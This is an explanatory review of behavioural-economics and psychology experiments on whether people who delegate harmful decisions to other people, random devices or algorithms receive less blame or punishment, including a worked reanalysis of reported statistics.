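# Does Delegating Harmful Decisions to Algorithms Reduce Blame? The Experimental Evidence

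## What do these experiments measure?

People and organisations often delegate decisions to others, and increasingly to software. When such a decision hurts someone, onlookers must decide whether the person who delegated it, the software, the firm that built it, or nobody is responsible. Behavioural economists and moral psychologists have run experiments to test whether the delegator, the person or organisation that hands over the decision, receives less blame when the delegate is a machine. If so, the machine provides moral cover, which is protection from blame or guilt that the delegator gains by letting it make the harmful decision. The experiments differ a good deal in whom participants judge and in what counts as blame, and these differences cause much of the apparent disagreement between them.

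### Three comparisons

Suppose a manager has to lay off ten of her hundred staff. She runs their attendance and output records through a program and dismisses the ten people it selects. Two of them had low output only because they had been on sick leave, which the program ignored.

A current lawsuit makes similar allegations. In July 2026, a group of employees claimed that Meta had used AI systems and activity data to choose whom to lay off, and that the method fell hardest on people who had taken medical, parental or family leave (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). Meta answered that people, not AI, made the decisions. A judge declined to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). Meta did not blame AI for the decisions, but a defendant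 in a discrimination suit may have legal reasons for this that have little to do with how the public assigns blame.

An experimenter could ask onlookers three different things about the invented manager:

- Do they blame her less than if she had picked the same ten names herself?
- Do they blame her less than if she had handed the list to a human consultant, who then picked the same ten names?
- Do they blame the program less than they would blame a consultant who picked those names?

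Moral cover is about how people treat the manager, so only the questions about her measure it directly. Comparing a manager who uses the program with one who decides herself shows whether using the program benefits her. Comparing the program with the consultant shows whether any benefit comes from using a machine or from delegating in general. If she benefits equally from either delegate, she has a motive to delegate but no particular motive to automate.

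Comparing how much people blame the program and the consultant does not show whether the manager is blamed less for using the program. If onlookers blame the program less than they blame the consultant, the remaining blame may fall on the manager, the software company, the dismissed workers, or nobody. The manager could even be blamed more than if she had used a consultant, because the consultant would have taken some of the blame.

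Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tracked this movement of blame among 199 mock jurors in the United States. Each juror read two cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data, and divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The experimenters then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror first gave the victim 10 percent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. The second time, the same juror raised the victim's share to 25 and the user's to 45, and lowered the deployer's to 30.

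Most jurors did not go that far. Of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, 71 moved some of its share to the victim, the user or both, but that count includes jurors who raised everyone's share in proportion. The victim or the user gained more than a proportional amount in 26 of 95 responses, or 27 percent. Some of those shifts may be ordinary changes of mind, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. Even so, the experiment shows that blaming a machine and excusing the company behind it are separate judgements. The manager in the layoffs case, who runs a program that someone else may have built, is more like the user here than the deployer.

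### Blame, responsibility and punishment

Philosophers use "blame" broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) lists beliefs, emotions and sanctions among the responses blaming can involve. Experimenters need a narrower definition, and here blame means a negative moral judgement of an agent for a harm, which participants usually express on a rating scale.

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish blame from anger, which people can feel about the weather, and from the judgement that an act was wrong, which concerns the act more than the person. In their account, an observer first notices that something has violated a norm, then looks for an agent who caused it. If there is none, the observer may be angry or sad but has no one to blame. If there is one, the observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally. Blame for an intentional act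 depends on the agent's reasons, while blame for an unintentional one depends on whether the agent should have prevented the harm and could have done so.

The manager meant to dismiss ten people but did not mean to penalise anyone for being ill, so much of her blame depends on whether she should have checked the list and could have spotted the mistake. Using a program can reduce her blame by making her look less like the cause, or by making the error look like something she could not have known about. It can also increase her blame if observers think that a program needs closer checking than a colleague does.

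Causal responsibility, which a person has if her action helped bring about an outcome, is only one part of blame. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that judgements of how wrong an act is depend mainly on what the agent believed and wanted, whereas judgements of blame and punishment also depend on whether the agent caused the harm. Experimenters who ask participants only how wrong an act was may therefore miss an effect of delegation that works by weakening the apparent causal link between the person and the harm.

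Felt responsibility is the decision-maker's own sense of having caused the harm, often accompanied by guilt. Only she can report it, and it need not match what others think of her. Punishment is a penalty that someone imposes on her for the harm. It is the easiest of these to observe, and some economists use it as a stand-in for blame, as Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) do in *Hiding Behind Machines*, an experiment on delegating to an algorithm. It is an imperfect stand-in because people can blame someone without punishing her and can punish out of spite.

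### The retribution gap

Causing harm, deserving blame and being punished usually go together. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian causes the injury, deserves blame for it and goes to prison. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) contrasts this example with harm done by machines. People who suffer a harm look for a culprit who deserves to be punished. Danaher argues that as robots act with less human control, they will cause more harm, and people will look for a culprit among the robots and their makers but often find no suitable one. The robot lacks the beliefs, intentions and moral understanding that would make it deserve punishment. Its programmers may not have intended or foreseen what it learned to do, and they work in large teams in which no individual controls the result. Danaher calls this mismatch between the wish to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves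 it the retribution gap.

Danaher distinguishes this from a compensation gap, which lawmakers can close by making firms pay regardless of fault. Philosophers had already raised a related worry about autonomous weapons, which The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

One reply is that people will happily punish the machine. Danaher recalls Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a BBC comedy, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. But most machines do not provoke that reaction, and Danaher worries that manufacturers might design ones that do, to draw blame away from themselves. Another reply is to treat senior managers like military commanders, who answer for what their troops do. Danaher grants that this might close the gap, but it risks punishing people for things they knew nothing about. The standard example is the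 Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed for his troops' war crimes although he had allegedly lost contact with them.

The argument leaves open what people do when they find no suitable culprit. They may give up, which gives the delegator moral cover, or they may blame whoever is closest, which Danaher calls moral scapegoating. The "moral crumple zone", a human operator who absorbs blame for a system they barely control, is a similar idea. Feier and colleagues see a possible sign of the gap in Arizona, where people attacked self-driving cars and harassed their passengers after one such car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Danaher restricts the argument to highly autonomous robots, and a manager who reads a list of names and signs it is still a suitable target for blame.

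### Games and vignettes

Economists use games that pay real money to test how people behave. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum between herself and another player, who has no say. An experimenter can let the dictator delegate this decision to a person or a program and then let others respond. The usual response is costly punishment, in which a participant pays some of their own money to reduce another participant's payment. The punisher may be the victim or a third party whom the decision did not harm.

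Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) ran a game of this kind in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, but with advice instead of delegation. Decision-makers could keep 100 points and leave a charity nothing, or keep 60 and give it 40. Some first read advice from another person or from the language model GPT-4. A separate group of 633 American evaluators then judged them. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishment, and each point spent removed three from the decision-maker. An evaluator who spent 10 points on a selfish decision-maker kept 60 and cut the decision-maker's 100 to 70. Every 100 points were worth £4.

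The evaluators set a punishment for each of the ten possible combinations of advice and behaviour before they knew what their own decision-maker had done. The experimenters later picked one evaluator in ten at random, matched each with a real decision-maker and carried out the one choice that applied. This approach, called the strategy method, provides answers even for situations that rarely arise and lets the experimenter compare how the same person treats different cases. Its weakness is that people planning for a list of possibilities may respond differently from people who have just lost money. Seeing the cases side by side may also prompt people to treat them alike, or to notice the difference that interests the experimenter. Leib and colleagues shuffled the order of the advice conditions and found that it made no difference to punishment.

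Psychologists more often use vignette experiments, in which participants judge a described, usually hypothetical, case. An experimenter might write two versions of the layoffs story, one with a program and one with a consultant, then give each to a different group and compare the ratings. Vignettes can cover dismissals, car crashes and medical errors, which researchers could not stage in a laboratory. But participants lose nothing by answering one way or another, and they may report the blame they think sounds right.

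It also matters whether participants rate each party separately or divide a fixed amount of blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated a human and an AI in the same case separately, and in one condition the average blame was about 94 for the human and 25 for the AI. Those averages add up to more than 100, so participants could blame one more without blaming the other less. The mock jurors in the liability experiment had to divide a fixed 100 percent, so any increase in the AI's share reduced someone else's.

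Paid games avoid some of these problems but have others. The harm is losing a few pounds rather than a job. Because punishing costs money, a game can understate disapproval, and 155 of the 633 evaluators never spent a point. A game can also overstate disapproval, as Leib and colleagues note, because an anonymous player never has to face the person punished.

Their experiment also shows that whether the source of advice seems to matter can depend on the measure. After each punishment decision, the evaluators placed responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the advisor). When a selfish decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human advisor and 35.7 for an AI, so those who followed the AI were held slightly more responsible. Yet the evaluators spent almost the same amount on punishing them: 4.35 points after human advice and 4.33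 after AI advice. The split in responsibility was similar among evaluators who punished and those who never did, so indifferent participants do not explain the mismatch. Leib and colleagues suggest that evaluators may have been unwilling to spend points over so small a difference, or that the responsibility scale drew attention to the advisor while the punishment question concerned only the decision-maker. They had not registered a prediction about responsibility in advance, so the responsibility result is less secure.

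### Effect sizes and interaction tests

The two-point gap in responsibility was tiny but statistically significant, which means that chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large if the true difference were zero. An effect size puts differences on a common scale, so that readers can compare a gap in points with a gap in pounds. The most familiar one, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Here the standard deviation was about 26 points, so d was roughly 0.08. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

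Many claims about moral cover also need an interaction test, which checks whether an effect differs between conditions. Suppose 400 people rate a manager's blame for layoffs from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2. Half read about a firm where she could have a consultant choose whom to lay off, and half about a firm where she could have a program choose. Within each half, 100 people read that she chose the names herself and 100 read that she delegated the choice.

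| | She chose | She delegated | Reduction in blame | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant available | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Program available | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With groups of this size, the reduction of 0.8 is statistically significant (p is about 0.005) and the reduction of 0.4 is not (p is about 0.16). These two results do not show that the program protects her more than the consultant does. That claim depends on the difference between the two reductions, which is only 0.4 and is noisier than either reduction because it combines the errors of four averages instead of two. The interaction test gives a p of about 0.32, so the data are quite compatible with equal protection from both. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of this size, the experimenter would need nearly 800 people in each of the four groups.

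## Does handing a harmful decision to another person reduce punishment?

A program gives the manager in the layoffs example special protection only if it shields her from blame more than a human consultant would. Experiments with human delegates provide the baseline for that comparison. The McShane Group, which supplies interim executives to firms in trouble, advertised that such an executive could make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders would not inherit the resentment. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, quoted the advertisement and built a game to test whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it.

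### The delegation game

Four players share 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs (about $2.40 at the time). One player is the dictator, one is her potential delegate and two are receivers. The dictator can choose a fair split, which gives everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gives her and the delegate 9 points each and the receivers 1 point each. She can instead pass the choice to the delegate, who must then pick one of the two splits.

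The delegate earns the same as the delegator, has no extra information and cannot refuse the task. The design therefore removes the ordinary reasons for delegating, such as expertise or lack of time.

The experimenters then draw one of the two receivers at random. That receiver can spend one point to remove up to seven points from the other players, in any combination, as long as nobody falls below zero. If the dictator chooses the unfair split and the receiver removes all seven points from her, the dictator ends with 2 points and the receiver with none. Both receivers answer by the strategy method, while delegates choose only when a dictator has handed them the decision.

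Bartling and Fischbacher ran four main versions of the game with 548 students in Zurich, none of whom studied economics or psychology. The versions differed in whether the dictator could delegate and whether the receivers could punish. Each student played only one version.

### Whom the receivers punished

When dictators could delegate and receivers could punish, the receivers removed these amounts on average:

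| What happened | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegate chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Dictator chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Delegate chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Receivers punished the dictator about 70 percent less for the same unfair result when she delegated the decision, and the delegate lost roughly as many points as the dictator avoided losing. Receivers' responses varied widely when the dictator chose the unfair split herself, with 29 of 71 taking all seven points from her and 19 punishing nobody.

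Delegating did not spare the dictator all punishment. She lost 1.31 points when her delegate chose the unfair split, whereas a delegate who had played no part lost only 0.75 when the dictator chose it herself. The difference makes sense, because only the dictator could have guaranteed the fair split.

To test whether receivers would learn to see through the tactic with experience, Bartling and Fischbacher had 96 students play the game ten times, with new groups in each round. Dictators lost an average of 3.43 points to punishment when they chose the unfair split themselves and 0.86 when a delegate chose it, and neither figure showed a trend over the rounds. But dictators delegated more often as the game went on, 53 percent of the time in the first five rounds and 66 percent in the last five.

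### Why dictators delegated

When receivers could not punish, 6 of 35 dictators (17 percent) delegated. When receivers could punish, 20 of 36 (56 percent) did, and the share who chose the unfair split themselves fell from 66 to 17 percent. Both versions had the same choices and sums, so the threat of punishment is the best explanation for the rise in delegation. It cannot explain why six dictators delegated when nobody could punish them. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that these dictators may have hoped for the larger payment without having to see themselves as greedy.

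The option to delegate did not clearly make the receivers poorer. When receivers could punish, 39 percent of groups ended with the unfair split if delegation was possible and 38 percent if it was not. When they could not punish, the figures were 80 and 65 percent, but with only about 35 groups in each version, chance could explain that gap.

Delegation hurt recipients much more in the three experiments that Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) describe in *Self-Interest through Delegation*. Their principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Repeated hiring probably contributed to this, because a principal who can choose among agents can keep one who gives little, and so get a selfish result without choosing the amount herself.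 The Zurich dictators had only one possible delegate and, in the main versions, one attempt. Bartling and Fischbacher interpret Hamman and colleagues' result as diffusion of responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

### A formula for responsibility

Bartling and Fischbacher argue that receivers punish each player according to how much that player's move raised the probability of the unfair split, which would explain why they spare a dictator who could have prevented the harm.

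The calculation starts with what an observer expects before anyone has moved. Let *a* be the share of dictators who choose the unfair split themselves, *d* the share who delegate, and *b* the share of delegates who then choose the unfair split. The starting probability of an unfair result is

*p* = *a* + *d* × *b*

If the dictator delegates, the probability becomes *b*. If the delegate then chooses the unfair split, it becomes 1. Each player's responsibility is their share of the total rise from *p* to 1:

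dictator's share = (*b* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

delegate's share = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *p*)

Of the 36 dictators who could both delegate and face punishment, 6 chose the unfair split and 20 delegated. Eight of the 20 delegates chose the unfair split, so *b*, the probability that a delegate chooses it, is 0.4. Before the dictator decides, the probability of an unfair split is 6/36 + (20/36 × 0.4), or about 0.39. Delegating raises it to 0.40, and the delegate's unfair choice raises it to 1. The dictator caused 0.01 of the total rise of 0.61, which gives her 2 percent of the responsibility and the delegate 98 percent.

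A dictator who chooses the unfair split herself causes the whole rise in its probability and bears all the responsibility. If delegating lowers that probability from *p* to *b*, she bears none. If the final split is fair, nobody bears any responsibility.

Receivers do not know the true shares, so Bartling and Fischbacher paid 32 other students to guess them. Averaging over their guesses also gave 2 and 98 percent. Across the versions of the game they analysed, the formula explained 42 percent of the variation in punishment, compared with 21 percent for a measure of whether the outcome was unfair, 29 percent for a measure of how unkind each player's action was, and 37 percent for the product of those two measures.

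The formula still leaves much of the punishment unexplained. It assigns almost no responsibility to a dictator who delegates, yet receivers took 1.31 points from her, nearly a third of what they took when she made the unfair choice herself.

It also implies that how much delegating protects the dictator depends on the delegate's reputation. If everyone expects delegates to choose the unfair split 90 percent of the time, and *a* and *d* stay the same, the starting probability is 0.67. Delegating raises it to 0.90, and the dictator bears 70 percent of the responsibility.

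Bartling and Fischbacher tested a milder version of this idea. They removed the dictator's option to choose the unfair split directly, so she could get it only by delegating. Under the formula, she then bears 20 percent of the responsibility. Receivers took 1.53 points from her instead of 1.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 2.85 from the delegate instead of 3.96, a significant drop. Punishment of the delegate changed as the formula predicts, but the evidence that punishment of the dictator did is weak.

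### Delegating to a die

In another version, the dictator could hand the choice to a computerised die instead of a person. The experimenters set the die to pick the unfair split with probability 0.4, matching the behaviour of the human delegates, and everyone knew this probability. Among early experiments, this one comes closest to delegating to a machine.

Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.64 points to punishment. The average loss was 2.98 points when they delegated to a die and it produced the unfair split, and 1.31 when they delegated to a person who chose it. The die therefore reduced punishment by about a third and the human delegate by about 70 percent, and the difference between the two losses was statistically significant. Fewer dictators delegated to the die (39 percent) than to a person (56 percent), but the groups were small and this difference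 could be chance.

Delegating to a die also reduced total punishment. The dictator and the other well-paid player lost a combined 4.99 points when the dictator made the unfair choice herself, but 3.66 when the die determined it. Total punishment did not fall with a human delegate, because receivers took from the delegate what they did not take from the dictator. A die has no money to lose, and receivers only partly made up for that by punishing the dictator. The dictator therefore gained from a small laboratory version of the retribution gap that Danaher describes.

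Bartling and Fischbacher's formula is awkward to apply when the dictator delegates to a die. It assigns no responsibility to chance, so the dictator bears all of it if delegating raised the probability of the unfair split and none if delegating lowered it. The students who guessed at others' behaviour were evenly divided on which had happened, which gives the dictator an average responsibility of 50 percent. In fact, 11 of the 33 dictators chose the unfair split and 13 delegated, so the probability was 0.49 before the dictator's choice, and delegating to the die lowered it to 0.40. An observer who knew this and used the formula would not blame the dictator at all, yet she lost nearly 3 points. Receivers may have objected to her gambling with their money when she could have been fair.

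Software resembles a person in some ways and a die in others, so the result could go in either direction. A program can weigh evidence, as a person does, and people can blame its makers. But like a die, it has no money to lose, and people may not think it chose anything.

### Delegates without real power

Unlike the Zurich delegate, the consultant in the layoffs example has no fair option, because he has to name ten people. In *Three Essays on Incentives in Small Groups*, Oexl (2012) reports an experiment, run with Zachary Grossman, on delegates who also had no fair option. Groups of four in California divided $20. The dictator could give everyone $5, or give herself and the delegate $9 each and leave $2 to one receiver and nothing to the other. If she delegated, the delegate could decide only which receiver got nothing.

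Receivers took $2.58 on average from a dictator who chose an unfair split directly and $1.92, about a quarter less, from one who delegated. They took $1.72 from a delegate whose choice could not prevent an unfair split, compared with $0.95 from one who made no choice. These results do not fit Bartling and Fischbacher's formula, which assigns all the responsibility here to the dictator who delegates and none to the delegate, because delegating makes an unfair split certain.

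In a second version, the delegate could only click a button that made the computer pick between the two unfair splits. Delegating cut the dictator's loss by a similar amount, from $2.17 to $1.64, but the delegate's loss hardly changed ($1.06 without delegation and $1.20 with it). Oexl concludes that receivers blame a delegate only if he has some choice. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that delegating helps the dictator, since only 32 receivers played the button version and the difference between delegates' losses after delegation in the two versions ($1.72 and $1.20) was only borderline significant (p = 0.09).

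In both experiments described so far, the victims did the punishing. In the main game of Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), a third party could punish instead, at no cost. The first player had the right to divide $10 with a poorer player. She could divide it herself or sell that right to an intermediary, who then had to keep at least the price he had paid. If she sold it for $10, the intermediary had nothing left to share, so she ended up with $10 and the poorer player with nothing, just as if she had kept all the money herself.

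Third parties took an average of $5.22 from a player who kept $10 directly and $4.30 from one who sold the right for $10, a drop of about 18% even though the intermediary had no discretion. Coffman's explanation is that people judge an act by its direct consequences, so an extra step between the person and the harm makes the act look better. About half of the 1,728 punishment decisions imposed no penalty, and 36 of the 64 participants punished the direct choice more harshly at least once.

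The result depended on the setting. In another of Coffman's games, which involved taking money instead of keeping it, using a third party made no reliable difference. In a follow-up with 24 participants, the first player could let the poorer player start with the $10 and then have an intermediary take it back. When the first player used the intermediary, punishment for making $10 fell from $7.67 to $6.38, but punishment for profits of $6, $7 or $8 did not fall.

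These reductions in punishment of a quarter and a fifth are probably a better guide to the layoffs example than the 70 percent reduction in Zurich, because a manager who tells a consultant to pick ten names has already decided that ten people will lose their jobs. The comparison is rough, since the experiments used different payments, participants and rules for punishing.

### Whether credit moves as blame does

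Machiavelli advised princes to delegate unpopular measures and hand out favours themselves. In *Receiving Credit*, Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) tested the advice about favours by changing the Zurich game so that receivers could add as many as seven points to the payments of the dictator and the delegate, at no cost to themselves. The players were American students who took part online.

Receivers gave an average of 3.24 extra points to a dictator who chose the fair split herself and 2.13 to one whose delegate chose it. Delegating therefore reduced her credit by about 1.1 points, and the delegate gained as much. Receivers also gave points after unfair splits, which the formula does not predict. They gave 0.53 to a dictator who chose the unfair split herself and 1.67 to one whose delegate chose it. Argenton and colleagues suggest that receivers treated about 1.9 points, roughly what they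 gave a bystander, as a normal reward, and punished people by giving them less. On that reading, which they call speculative, delegating reduced the dictator's blame after an unfair split by about as much as it reduced her credit after a fair one.

Delegating to a die did not clearly change either reward. Dictators received 3.01 points for being fair themselves and 2.76 after a fair roll, and 1.01 for being unfair themselves and 1.24 after an unfair roll. Chance could explain both differences. In the Zurich experiment, delegating to a die reduced punishment by about a third, so the evidence that a random device protects the delegator is mixed. The two experiments measured blame differently, however. Receivers here could withhold a reward that was free to give, while those in Zurich paid to take money away.

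### When delegating pays

*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* argues that dictator games capture immoral behaviour only indirectly, because they treat an unequal division of money as a wrong. Onlookers may be less forgiving when the harm is a lost job or an injury. People can also resent an obvious attempt to pass on blame. Garofalo and Rott (2018), in *Shifting Blame?*, found that receivers punished unfair divisions more when a spokesperson announced them.

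A dictator who delegates gives up control of the outcome, but in the Zurich experiment she earned more on average by delegating. The delegate chose the unfair split with probability 0.4, leaving her 9 points minus 1.31 in punishment, and the fair split with probability 0.6, leaving her 5 minus 0.24. That averages 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split herself and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. She had little to lose by delegating because receivers punished dictators who chose the unfair split themselves so heavily that it earned no more than the fair one.

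When punishment is weaker, a dictator can earn more by choosing the unfair split herself than by delegating. Argenton and colleagues also reran the original punishment game with their American students, who took only 1.96 points from a dictator who chose the unfair split herself and 1.00 from one whose delegate chose it. In that experiment, 24 percent of delegates were unfair. A dictator would have earned about 7.0 points on average by choosing the unfair split herself and about 5.6 by delegating. At those levels of punishment, about 70 percent of delegates would have to be unfair for delegating to earn her as much. Twelve percent of the dictators delegated.

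Many dictators do not delegate even when they know that the delegate will be unfair. In Oexl's experiment, where every delegate with a choice had to pick an unfair split, 15 of 40 dictators delegated and 13 chose an unfair split themselves, although delegating would have saved them money. Oexl suggests that using someone else to do harm may feel wrong in itself.

An organisation can usually reduce the risk by picking its delegate, as the principals in Hamman and colleagues' experiment did. Hiring a consultant known for harsh cuts makes the result more predictable, but under Bartling and Fischbacher's formula it also shifts much of the responsibility back to the client. The receivers in Oexl's experiment punished less than the formula predicts, taking a quarter less from the dictator who delegated even though they knew that delegating guaranteed an unfair split.

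## Is a person punished less when the delegate is a machine?

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers of Lufthansa, its main domestic rival, noticed a sharp rise in fares. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, which had allegedly responded to a jump in demand. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier and colleagues opened the 2021 preprint of their paper with this exchange. Their experiment tested whether people are punished less when they delegate to algorithms.

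The algorithm that Feier and colleagues used performed a task, unlike the die in the Zurich experiment, and did it as well as the people it replaced.

### A puzzle that pays someone else

The participants, 149 students at a German university, each had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed three patterns in a row, and the student had to pick the fourth from four options by following the circles and ignoring the other shapes and the colours. On average, students got 4.2 wrong.

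The computer then drew one answer at random, and another participant received a bonus only if it was correct. Each student could let their own ten answers count or use a delegate's instead. The delegate was another participant for 76 students and an algorithm for 73. Students learned which kind of delegate was on offer only after finishing the puzzles.

The harm here is a bonus missed because of a mistake. Unlike the delegator in the dictator games, who profits from the unfair outcome, the delegator here gains nothing from a wrong answer and may delegate simply because she expects the delegate to do better.

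Feier and colleagues set the algorithm to make as many errors as the students in the same session, and showed everyone a chart of the delegate's performance. They chose visual puzzles because they thought people would doubt that a machine could fail at arithmetic. They gave the algorithm no name, voice or face, so that students would be less likely to think it had a mind.

The person who stood to receive the bonus then evaluated the student who had made the choice, and could raise or lower that student's payment by up to 40 units (€4). Feier and colleagues mention no charge for doing either, so this was not costly punishment. Each evaluator chose four amounts before learning the outcome (the strategy method), one for each case in which the student did the task or delegated it, and the task succeeded or failed. Evaluators could not change the payment of a human delegate.

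### What the evaluators paid

| Delegate available | Outcome | Average reward for own work | Average reward after delegating | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Success | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 | 0.720 |
| Machine | Success | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 | 0.106 |
| Person | Failure | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 | 0.559 |
| Machine | Failure | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 | 0.041 |

Every average in the table is a reward, so "less punishment" in this experiment means a larger average reward. Evaluators typically gave something even to a student whose own wrong answer had cost them the bonus. Some evaluators did take money away, since the amounts they chose after failures varied too widely for all of them to be zero or more.

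After a failure, delegating to a person made almost no difference to the average reward. Delegating to the machine raised it by 4.43 units, or about 44 cents, in an experiment that paid students about €13.50 each. Feier and colleagues concluded that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than by delegating to other people.

In their 2021 preprint, Feier and colleagues wrote that delegators shifted blame when an artificial agent caused the bad outcome. In the version published in 2022, they instead described lower punishment, which fits the design better. Evaluators could adjust only one person's payment, so the experiment cannot show whether any blame moved to the algorithm.

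### Does the machine protect better than the person?

The conclusion compares two delegates, but each p-value in the table concerns only one of them. As with the invented layoffs figures, the comparison requires an interaction test, which Feier and colleagues do not report.

The figures that Feier and colleagues published are enough for an approximate test. The estimates below are new calculations from those figures and do not appear in the paper. A test on the individual answers, which the researchers have put online, would be more exact.

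A paired t-test divides an average difference by its standard error, which measures how much that average typically varies by chance. This ratio, t, and the group size determine the p-value. Anyone who knows the difference, the p-value and the group size can therefore calculate the standard error.

| After a failure | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward for delegating | 0.97 | 4.43 |
| Published p-value | 0.559 | 0.041 |
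| Value of t that gives this p-value | 0.59 | 2.08 |
| Standard error (extra reward divided by t) | 1.65 | 2.13 |

Delegating to a machine protected people by 3.46 units more than delegating to a person did (4.43 minus 0.97). Because the two groups were made up of different students, the standard error of that gap is the square root of 1.65² + 2.13², or about 2.7. This gives a t of about 1.28 and a p-value of about 0.20. If the two kinds of delegate protected people equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

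A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Students received 12.96 units on average when their machine delegate failed and 8.26 when their human delegate failed. The gap of 4.70 units is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.22, Cohen's d ≈ 0.2). Part of it is unrelated to delegation, because evaluators in the machine group also gave 1.24 units more to students who failed by their own work.

These results do not show that the two delegates protect a person from punishment equally well. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 3.46-unit gap runs from about −1.9 to 8.8, so the data are compatible with a small disadvantage for the machine and with an advantage more than twice the estimate.

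The experiment was too small to settle the matter. Feier and colleagues had calculated that they needed 73 people per treatment for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 5 units from delegating, which is a suitable number for testing one kind of delegate. The same chance of detecting a gap of 3.46 units between the two kinds would require roughly 350 people per treatment, nearly five times the actual number. With the actual groups, the chance of detecting that gap was about one in four.

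Even the narrower finding, that people are punished less for delegating to a machine than for doing the work themselves, is fragile. The table contains four comparisons, and if delegation made no difference in any of them, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 20 percent. A common correction for running four tests lowers the threshold to 0.0125, which the finding's p-value of 0.041 does not meet. Feier and colleagues call their findings a first indication and say that others would have to replicate them to rule out an artefact.

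### Success mattered more than delegation

Evaluators cared far more about whether the answer was right than about who had supplied it. In the machine group, a student who relied on their own work received 15.25 units less after a failure than after a success, and a student who delegated to the machine received 14.04 units less. Delegating reduced the penalty for failure by only about 8 percent.

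Delegating to the machine raised the average reward by 4.43 units after failures and 3.22 units after successes. Feier and colleagues treat the two outcomes differently because only the increase after failures was significant, but the estimates are close given how noisy they are. Evaluators may have slightly approved of using the machine whatever the outcome, which would not be moral cover.

The result for human delegates is also odd, because delegating to a person protected dictators well in Zurich but here raised the reward after a failure by less than one unit. One reason may be that these evaluators, unlike the Zurich receivers, could punish only the delegator. Also, a student who got a puzzle wrong had not chosen to hurt anyone, so there was less guilt for a delegate to take over. A machine that protects delegators slightly better than a human delegate does here might protect them less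 than a human delegate would in a setting where human delegates protect people well.

Students did not seem to expect special treatment for using a machine. Of those who could delegate to one, 56 percent did, compared with 46 percent of those who could delegate to a person, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Students' opinion of their own work mattered more than the type of delegate. Each additional error they believed they had made raised the odds of delegating by about half, with either delegate. Students who disliked risk also delegated more.

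The students had little money to gain by planning ahead. At each group's average error rate, a student would have earned about 3.8 units (38 cents) more from the evaluators by delegating to the machine than by relying on their own work, and about 0.8 units (8 cents) more by delegating to a person.

### An earlier experiment with the opposite result

In an earlier related experiment, *Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018), two of the three researchers tested whether people would hand a machine a task that affected a third party, and how an impartial observer would judge that choice. People hesitated to delegate to the machine, and observers were relatively critical of those who did.

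Gogoll and Uhl tested whether people thought the machine less useful than a person or trusted it less. Neither explained the pattern, and nor did the other explanations they tried in a survey after the experiment. They suggest that people may simply object to machines doing tasks with moral consequences. Such an aversion would work against moral cover, because the delegator would lose approval for delegating before anyone knew whether it had gone well.

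The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because Feier and colleagues found a benefit by comparing delegation to a machine with a student's own work, and only when the outcome was bad. But together the experiments leave the direction of the effect uncertain, and the later one is too small to outweigh the earlier one.

### When a programmer stands behind the machine

Laboratory experiments usually don't show participants who made the algorithm, but Chevrier and Teixeira (2024), in *Algorithm Delegation and Responsibility*, included a programmer. Participants could delegate a decision about how to divide money to a person, a rule-based algorithm or an AI. The programmer fully controlled the rule-based algorithm but only partly controlled the AI.

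Participants delegated whether the intermediary was a person, a rule-based algorithm or an AI. When a person or a rule-based algorithm produced an unequal division, others saw the delegator as less responsible and the person or the programmer as more responsible. The rule-based algorithm therefore shifted responsibility much as the human delegate did in Zurich, except that it shifted to the programmer. When the AI produced the unequal division, others held neither the delegator nor the programmer responsible.

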